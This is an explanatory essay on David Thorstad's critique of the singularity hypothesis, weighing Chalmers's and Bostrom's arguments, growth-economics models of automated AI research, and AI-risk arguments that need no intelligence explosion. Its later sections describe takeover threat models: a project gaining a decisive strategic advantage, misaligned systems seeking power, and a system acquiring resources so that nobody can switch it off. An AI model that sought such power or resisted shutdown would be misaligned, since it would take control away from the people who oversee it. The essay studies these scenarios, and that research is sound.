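# David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" and how much AI risk arguments depend on an intelligence explosion

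## What is the singularity hypothesis, and how good are Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for it?

The singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems, once they can improve themselves, will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate, for long enough to exceed humans by orders of magnitude and to break with all earlier history. The supposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Writers on the subject call the resulting acceleration an intelligence explosion. For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Academic philosophers have debated it seriously since about 2010, partly because one well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity starts from it.

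David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions nobody has adequately supported, and that two leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not provide that support. In the abstract of the 2022 working paper of the same title, he called these assumptions "implausible", which he changed to "undersupported" in the journal version. An assumption can lack support without being unlikely, and most of the published argument supports only the weaker claim. Thorstad still thinks the hypothesis is false, and defended that view in a November 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

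### Good's argument and the part Thorstad disputes

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic reasoning in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the crucial step. If people can build a machine that designs better than they do, that machine can build something better than anything people could have built. Because people built the machine, it can therefore build something better than itself.

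The step is plausible, but it leaves open how much better each machine is than its maker and how long each one takes to build. If the improvements shrink fast enough from one machine to the next, the total improvement stays small.

Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), the claim that its growth accelerates, and the claim that the acceleration ends in a discontinuity in human history. The discontinuity comes when machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's fate. Advocates differ on how much intelligence must grow to reach that point. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, while Chalmers describes a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

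Earlier critics mostly doubted that "general intelligence" is one measurable thing, or that machines would come near the human level any time soon. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the concept makes sense and that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that its intelligence can then keep growing at an accelerating rate across several orders of magnitude, so someone could expect human-level AI next year and still agree with him.

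### Why the shape of the curve matters

Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and has to reach 1,000. Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year, and at 0.02 a year it takes about 50,000 years. Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage each year. At 2 percent a year it takes about 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it takes about 20. Thorstad points out that even this last pace is slow for an explosion, and that most advocates therefore have in mind hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

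Chalmers quotes a 1996 illustration by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute, of how computing speed could become infinite at a finite date. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers work twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the one after that takes three. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Chalmers immediately notes that physical limits would stop this process at some point. It remains an open question whether that would happen only after machines had far surpassed people.

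Real quantities sometimes follow a hyperbola for a while. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to historical world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The fit to past data was reasonable, since population growth had been accelerating, and the total went from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. The growth rate then fell, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

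This is why Thorstad insists that the acceleration must be "sustained". The hypothesis requires it to continue while intelligence multiplies many times over, and rapid growth today is weak evidence that it will. In a comment on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why more than a few days of explosive growth should be necessary. Thorstad replied that the requirement follows from the claim that there will be a discontinuity. Acceleration that soon fades yields something like population growth since 1800, which is impressive but hardly a break with history. On this view, the only alternative is to posit one or more sudden leaps, which means giving up the appeal to recursive self-improvement.

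The reader had reason to be dissatisfied. If the break in history consists in people no longer being the most intelligent agents, it might come well before intelligence has grown a thousandfold. Thorstad's definition is fair, since it follows the hypothesis's best-known advocates. But the hypothesis so defined is a strong claim, and refuting it would not refute more modest ones.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

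Chalmers's argument distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a "defeater" prevents this, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the machines.

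The last step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers himself gives this halving sequence as an example of how the thesis might fail.

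As evidence that it holds, Chalmers cites Alan Turing. The difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it produced "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". On this reading, slightly more capable designers produce much better designs.

Thorstad has two objections. First, the example shows returns at only one time, and an unrepresentative one. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries or run into shortages and bottlenecks. A skeptic can accept that returns were high in the 1940s. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout does not save the example, because it is doubtful that Turing's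 machines could design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and the average person may well have been enormous.

The first objection seems decisive against the example. The example also compares "a computer" with "nothing", which gives no ratio, so it cannot show that gains are proportionate. The second objection does less damage to the wider argument, because Chalmers anticipated it. He lists a poor correlation between intelligence and design ability among the ways the thesis could fail, and then restates the whole argument without relying on intelligence. The restated argument requires only some capacity, such as programming ability, that lets systems with more of it build systems with proportionately more again, and a link from that capacity to others that people care about. Whether any such capacity exists is an open question, but the fact that Turing had cleverer contemporaries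 is not evidence against it.

Thorstad is not entirely fair to Chalmers on the scope of the thesis. When he quotes it, he replaces the words "or increases of a certain sort" with an ellipsis. Chalmers also says that one might reasonably doubt the thesis across all possible systems and all the way to infinity, so he requires it to hold only for some class of systems and for a limited number of steps, say a hundred. The timescale is modest too, since a hundredfold rise over three decades, in steps of 10 percent, means a new generation about every seven months.

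Thorstad also leaves out what Chalmers says before and after the Turing example. Chalmers opens that paragraph by calling diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle". Just after the example, he adds that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. Leaving out these passages makes Chalmers seem more careless than he was.

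On the evidence, though, Thorstad is right, and Chalmers comes close to saying so. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his original article. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that ever-smaller increases converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each step to be of at least a certain size. They do, but that leaves open whether steps of that size keep coming. On that question, Chalmers pointed back to his argument about small differences between designers and offered no new data. He called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, said the success of his arguments might depend largely on it, and admitted he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

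The same reply contains a parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests this is because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the limits of the human brain probably cause diminishing returns. AI design may well be different, but the form of Good's argument can't show that, since the parody has the same form. It has to be shown from facts about AI design.

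### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the hypothesis a more detailed defence in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). At its centre is a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An explosion follows if optimization power is high while recalcitrance stays low.

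How explosive the growth is depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. Suppose the system does its own design work, with effort proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, which is ordinary exponential growth and may be quite slow. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth from the stronger assumption that recalcitrance equals 1/I, so that each further unit of intelligence takes less effort as the system gets more intelligent.

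Set I = 1 at the moment when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as its human designers do. The humans supply 1 unit of effort, the system supplies I, and dividing the total by 1/I gives

dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

Bostrom supposes that capacity doubled every 18 months on human effort alone, which gives k = ln 2/18 per month. The solution is I/(1 + I) = ½e^(kt). The right side reaches 1 at 18 months, and the left side approaches 1 only as I goes to infinity, so I grows without bound as t approaches 18 months.

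| Growth from the starting point | Human effort alone | Human effort plus the system's own |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| 10-fold | 60 months | 15.5 months |
| 100-fold | 120 months | 17.7 months |
| 1,000-fold | 179 months | just under 18 months |
| Infinite | never | 18 months |

Even this curve is slower than the fastest scenario Bostrom considers. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. According to Thorstad, Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and he thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely.

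So the case needs reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad sorts Bostrom's into three groups. One group describes plausible improvements that would not go far enough. If the first human-level AI were an emulation of a human brain, programmers could soon simplify it and run it faster, though Bostrom concedes that diminishing returns might set in quickly. A system could also absorb the contents of the Library of Congress or move to better hardware. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the library and is not superintelligent. This reply is a little hasty, since no single person has read the whole collection and Bostrom is imagining a single mind that has. But a system would gain the library's knowledge only once, so the library is a poor source of sustained acceleration.

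Thorstad says that other reasons Bostrom gives restate the hope they are meant to support. For example, one clever software insight might be all that separates us from superintelligence, or AI systems might cross some threshold of general reasoning and then improve themselves rapidly. Both are possible, but on Thorstad's reading Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

The remaining argument, the historical one, matters most because Bostrom gets 1/I from it. He asks readers to suppose that capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law (the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) plus advances in software. If so, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, because the research needed to keep doubling transistor counts rose eighteenfold between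 1971 and 2014. He also objects that intelligence has not grown in step with hardware. He argues that correcting both errors shows that recalcitrance was rising.

The charge is only half right, because the eighteenfold rise in effort is per doubling, while Bostrom measures recalcitrance per unit of improvement. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip capacity by about three million. If twice the capacity counted as twice the intelligence, the effort needed for one more unit would have fallen more than a hundred-thousandfold, even with the extra researchers. Recalcitrance would then fall a little more slowly than 1/I, and in Bostrom's equation intelligence would still reach infinity in a finite time, only somewhat later.

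Correcting the measure of intelligence does change the result. If intelligence rises by equal steps while hardware multiplies, as the ratings of chess programs roughly have, the same history shows each step taking eighteen times as much effort at the end as at the beginning, and the curve bends downwards. Chalmers warned in 2010 that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Bostrom's example works on only one of these two scales, and in the passage Thorstad quotes he doesn't explain why that scale is the right one.

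### Who has to prove what

These criticisms rest on Thorstad's view that advocates of the singularity hypothesis bear the burden of proof. He says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he counts a claim as extraordinary if it is improbable before one looks at the specific evidence. Advocates therefore owe many excellent reasons for their growth claims, and we should have low confidence in those claims until they provide them. Showing that an explosion is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards one, is not enough.

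The argument then depends on how improbable accelerating growth is to begin with. Most growth processes level off, so a comparison with growth processes in general gives a low starting probability. Another commenter on the forum post proposed a comparison with the world economy instead. In 2020, the economist David Roodman fitted a model to thousands of years of output and found that growth had been roughly hyperbolic. Someone who takes that pattern seriously may see further acceleration as a continuation of the trend.

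Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50 percent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations give about 3 percent or less. Roodman was uneasy about the model's projections and asked, as quoted in Vox, what to make of "good models of the past" that "project an impossible future". Holden Karnofsky leans towards accepting the accelerating pattern, but in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous match for it. The model's implied growth was also already too high by 2020, at about 7 percent a year when the richest economies were managing about 2 percent.

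The economic argument also awkwardly resembles von Foerster's population forecast. Karnofsky describes the loop behind the economic pattern, in which more ideas bring more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. But population growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI might restore the loop if an economy could turn output directly into artificial researchers. That is a reason to think the old pattern could return, but it is a hypothesis about AI that the historical curve cannot confirm.

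The economic comparison weakens Thorstad's opening argument because it provides a precedent for accelerating growth over long periods. A very low starting probability therefore needs more defence than he gives it. But the comparison does not supply what Chalmers and Bostrom left out, and the commenter agreed that hyperbolic economic growth would not by itself imply a singularity in intelligence.

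Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom appears to have answered Thorstad in print. The fullest philosophical reply is *Rebooting the singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, which separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. The weak version predicts rapid progress once AI does AI research, but not the most extreme growth. They argue that it is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. The forum commenter had taken a similar approach, setting "intelligence" aside and asking whether AI could multiply the supply of research labour faster than research gets harder. Economists have tried to measure this, unlike the structure of intelligence space.

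## Do diminishing returns and bottlenecks rule out an intelligence explosion?

Besides his burden-of-proof argument, Thorstad gives four empirical reasons to expect the growth of machine intelligence to slow. Good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold up whole systems, hardware runs into physical limits, and intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. Most published replies come from growth economics.

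### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Economists call this falling research productivity, meaning that the same effort brings less and less progress. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty US approvals in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the research needed to keep doubling transistor counts had risen eighteenfold, a figure Thorstad also uses against Bostrom.

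Thorstad expects AI research to show the same diminishing returns. He argues that handing the work to machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it. Even a small decline in productivity becomes a large one when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

Progress can accelerate despite all of this, because research effort can also compound. The supply of human researchers grows slowly, but once AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce. Whether progress accelerates then depends on whether that workforce grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

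A standard model from growth economics makes this exact:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much work it does with a given amount of computing, and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, the same effort yields smaller percentage gains as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β)E^λ.

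Now suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as central values. With these values, each doubling of A makes further progress about twice as hard (2^1.01) but also doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of about 2.6 (2^1.40), so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. With λ = 1 and β = 2, each doubling makes research four times as hard and only twice as fast, so the next one takes twice as long. The table shows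 the total time if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace of software progress according to Chan and colleagues.

| Doublings completed | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 1.39) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 1, β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 7.9 months | 9 months | 13.5 months |
| 3 | 10.6 months | 13.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 5 | 14.1 months | 22.5 months | 11.6 years |
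| 10 (about 1,000-fold) | 17.7 months | 45 months | 384 years |

In a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow" even when AI does all the research. The case with r ≈ 1.39 is a counterexample. His paper avoids this mistake. In it, he defines falling productivity as a decline in what a fixed amount of effort yields, and he allows that artificial researchers may have many advantages over people. But on that definition, falling productivity alone is not evidence against an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how fast productivity falls compared with the growth in effort.

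In Thorstad's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21.5 times, while effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. When growth is steady, r is the number of output doublings divided by the number of effort doublings. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. Thorstad does not make this calculation, but it uses only figures that he cites.

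That does not show that the same is true of AI research. Doubling the number of transistors is not the same as doubling intelligence. Improving chips also does not get chip factories built, and Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as people, so r would be lower for labour alone.

### Estimates for AI software

The debate has therefore turned to the value of r for AI software, where improvements can be used in research almost at once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson made the same argument to philosophers in *Rebooting the singularity*, using estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. After a reader checked the draft, Kirk-Giannini agreed that one central estimate of r should be 1.66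 instead of 1.58, and that one 90 percent interval should be 0.82 to 2.42 instead of 0.082 to 2.42. The reader also put the median for linear programming, a method of optimisation, at about 1.08 instead of 1.51.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give newer figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with gains in software efficiency. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38.

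Chan and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, average these estimates to get the values in the table. They calculate that if r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace after about a year and a half of full automation.

This is less evidence than the number of publications suggests, because Chan and colleagues reuse Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and Ho also co-wrote the study behind Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's. Paper counts are a rough measure of research effort because they miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a design feature that language model developers took from computer vision. Spending on computing also grew quickly during the period, and some software improvements help only on large systems. Some of the progress attributed to research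 may therefore come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make r higher.

The value λ = 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and each doubling takes about 82 percent as long as the one before. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly than Chan and colleagues calculate.

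In the model, doubling the number of copies of an AI system doubles the research effort. A critic of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that AI copies are identical, while each human researcher brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented researcher could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to take weaker candidates. The critic accepted this for a few copies, but answered that a company staffed entirely by clones would have all the original's blind spots and suffer from groupthink. An explosion would involve millions of copies, far more than any research workforce economists have studied.

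### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's second reason is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. He takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can run faster without limit and the rest cannot run any faster, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) extends this to research that people and AI systems share. Suppose people still have to do a share 1 − α of the tasks. However much computing there is, research capacity cannot exceed

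L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is human labour and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. If σ is 0 and AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is ten times what people could do alone, as in Thorstad's example. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundred times, and it rises to ten thousand times once AI does 99 percent of the tasks. So a few remaining human tasks do rule out unlimited growth, but they may still allow an enormous speed-up, and under full automation this particular limit disappears.

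The speed of automation then matters. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models software and hardware research feeding into each other. According to Chan and colleagues, fast enough automation in both sectors could in principle cause an explosion in this model, even though some tasks resist automation. The result is theoretical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow down the rest.

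Full automation would not remove every bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible bottlenecks besides human labour: computing for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for training new models. Computing for experiments has received the most attention. If researchers must test their ideas in large experiments, a million extra researchers without extra computers may achieve little.

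Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, which measures how well labour can replace computing. They used 27 yearly observations of wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing, and an explosion is possible when r is also above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, computing eventually limits progress, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

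Their two versions of the model produced opposite results. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee, and the version based on the raw amount of computing gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest training runs also grew, which made experiments near that scale more expensive. The version based on the number of such experiments gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

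The data cannot show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing at all four companies, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The choice between the estimates depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but nobody knows how far this extends.

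Between these extremes, computing could slow the process without capping it. Ho and Whitfill use computing's share of research spending to estimate that 1 percent more computing adds about two-thirds of a percent to effective research effort. They say that if this is right and only labour grows, every estimate of r has to be divided by three. The central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold of 1, and only the very top of the interval for language models stays above it.

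A bottleneck can also leave room for a large one-time gain. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a moderately tight limit on how far labour can replace computing. Under that limit, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take about twelve days.

Time is a bottleneck too. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but it comes in rounds, because each system must be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build the next. Infinite growth in a finite time therefore requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Halving it each round is enough, but rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not shrink fast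 enough, however large the improvement in each round. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, likewise prove that any fixed delay before a new system joins the research prevents such growth in their models.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that such times can shrink indefinitely. This is a strong objection to literal hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, but reaching infinity isn't the important part of the hypothesis. A system that starts at 1 and gains the square of its current level every three months would go to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, growing more than a thousandfold in a year without any shortening of the rounds. Ord expects that growth could accelerate as AI shortens the research cycle, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. He adds that even a steady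 tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

### Physical limits

Moore's law is Thorstad's main example here as well. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits are harder to power without overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Most forecasters he cites expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has. He concludes that any way of improving AI will eventually meet similar obstacles.

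Thorstad's opponents agree that an intelligence explosion would eventually run into limits. Chan and colleagues state that r must eventually fall below 1, and Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data. They disagree with Thorstad about how far away the nearest ceiling is. An explosion driven by software could begin on existing chips, so the end of Moore's law would not prevent it.

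Thorstad suggests that algorithms, too, may already be close to the best possible. Recent history gives little sign of this. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the fall to software. This shows there was plenty of room for improvement until recently, but not how much is left. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. That estimate rests partly on judgement, and the scenario is closer to the weak singularity hypothesis than to the version Thorstad attacks.

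### Intelligence and computing power

Thorstad's last reason is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. He relies on a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose roughly in a straight line. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

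For chess and Go, the straight line depends on the choice of scale, a problem Chalmers raised. Players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which Ord notes is logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Ord's point does not automatically apply to weather forecasts or oil reservoirs, where performance has a more direct practical meaning.

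The economic model avoids the problem by measuring efficiency, or the number of artificial researchers, instead of intelligence. Ord remarks that such a model describes an efficiency or labour explosion, and that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model that could not do research, would hardly change the world. More copies of a system that matches the best human researchers would matter far more, but the step from many such researchers to a mind vastly beyond them still needs an argument, as well as the clear measure of intelligence that Thorstad demands.

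### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

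GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Models that do well on benchmarks also do not always make people more productive.

These figures show that automation is advancing quickly, which makes full automation a less remote assumption than it was when Thorstad wrote. They do not give a value for r, because estimating r requires separating the progress due to additional research effort from the progress due to additional computers. A day of an agent's running time is not equivalent to a day of useful research, and OpenAI's own report notes that growing computing power and human guidance also affect the results. Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

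Even an accurate measurement of r would apply only to the period it covered. Ord shows that good returns in one period cannot prove that growth will continue, and that poor returns cannot rule out a later acceleration. Measured returns are still evidence, but a forecast also depends on whether returns are rising or falling and on how short the research cycle can become.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments rather than more statistics on past progress. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. It could also test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones, and measure how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better training data. The most informative tests would require as much computing as training a leading model, which only a few organisations can afford.

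## Which arguments for AI risk survive without an intelligence explosion?

Thorstad said in his Into AI Safety interview that the singularity hypothesis was already losing popularity when he began writing about it around 2021. People worried about AI increasingly thought they had other arguments, backed by better data, that did not need an intelligence explosion. Whether those arguments hold without one depends on which claims in the older argument relied on it.

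### What the explosion contributes

The older argument, which Thorstad names after Bostrom and Yudkowsky, has three premises. The first is the singularity hypothesis. The second is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a system will not be benevolent just because it is intelligent. The third is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that power is useful for most goals. For example, a system designed to prove theorems and one designed to make paperclips would both achieve more with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch them off. The conclusion is that, unless people take serious precautions, humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

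Whether orthogonality and instrumental convergence are true doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves. But they only concern the goals a system might have, while an intelligence explosion would explain how it could achieve them.

The faster the takeoff, the more a project's head start increases its lead in capability over its rivals. Bostrom argues that in a fast or moderate takeoff a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Suppose two projects follow his growth equation and one is three months ahead. When the leader has improved a hundredfold from the starting point, the other has improved only about 7.5-fold, so the leader is about 13 times as capable. If both projects instead doubled their capability every 18 months, the same three-month lead would make the leader only 12 percent more capable.

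An intelligence explosion would also give the leading system extreme abilities, which Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". It could use them to form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Thorstad says that an argument for AI risk without an intelligence explosion has to show how AI could come to dominate even though slower progress gives competitors time to catch up and people time to react. It also has to show that systems with less extreme abilities could cause an existential catastrophe at all, and to explain why anyone should act now if the danger is more distant. Thorstad does not claim that no argument can meet these requirements. When a reader took him to mean that there was little left to worry about, he replied that arguments resting only on orthogonality and instrumental convergence are separate and need separate treatment.

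The main alternatives replace the explosion with quite different things:

| Argument | What replaces the explosion | Must one AI system dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI | Capable systems with bad goals, in wide use | No, many systems could take power between them |
| Very large numbers of AI workers | Numbers and coordination | No, but the workers must act together |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Competition that makes people unnecessary | No |
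| Seizure of power by people using AI | A group of people who want control | No, but the group must |
| Misuse | Attackers who want to cause destruction | No |

### Carlsmith's power-seeking argument

The most detailed alternative comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with more power. They do not have to improve themselves. Carlsmith gives six premises about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

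1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Aligned systems, which pursue what people intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65 percent).
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost power completely (40 percent).
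6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. A reader who accepts the other five figures but gives the fifth premise 4 percent gets 0.5 percent overall. Both of Thorstad's hurdles concern that premise.

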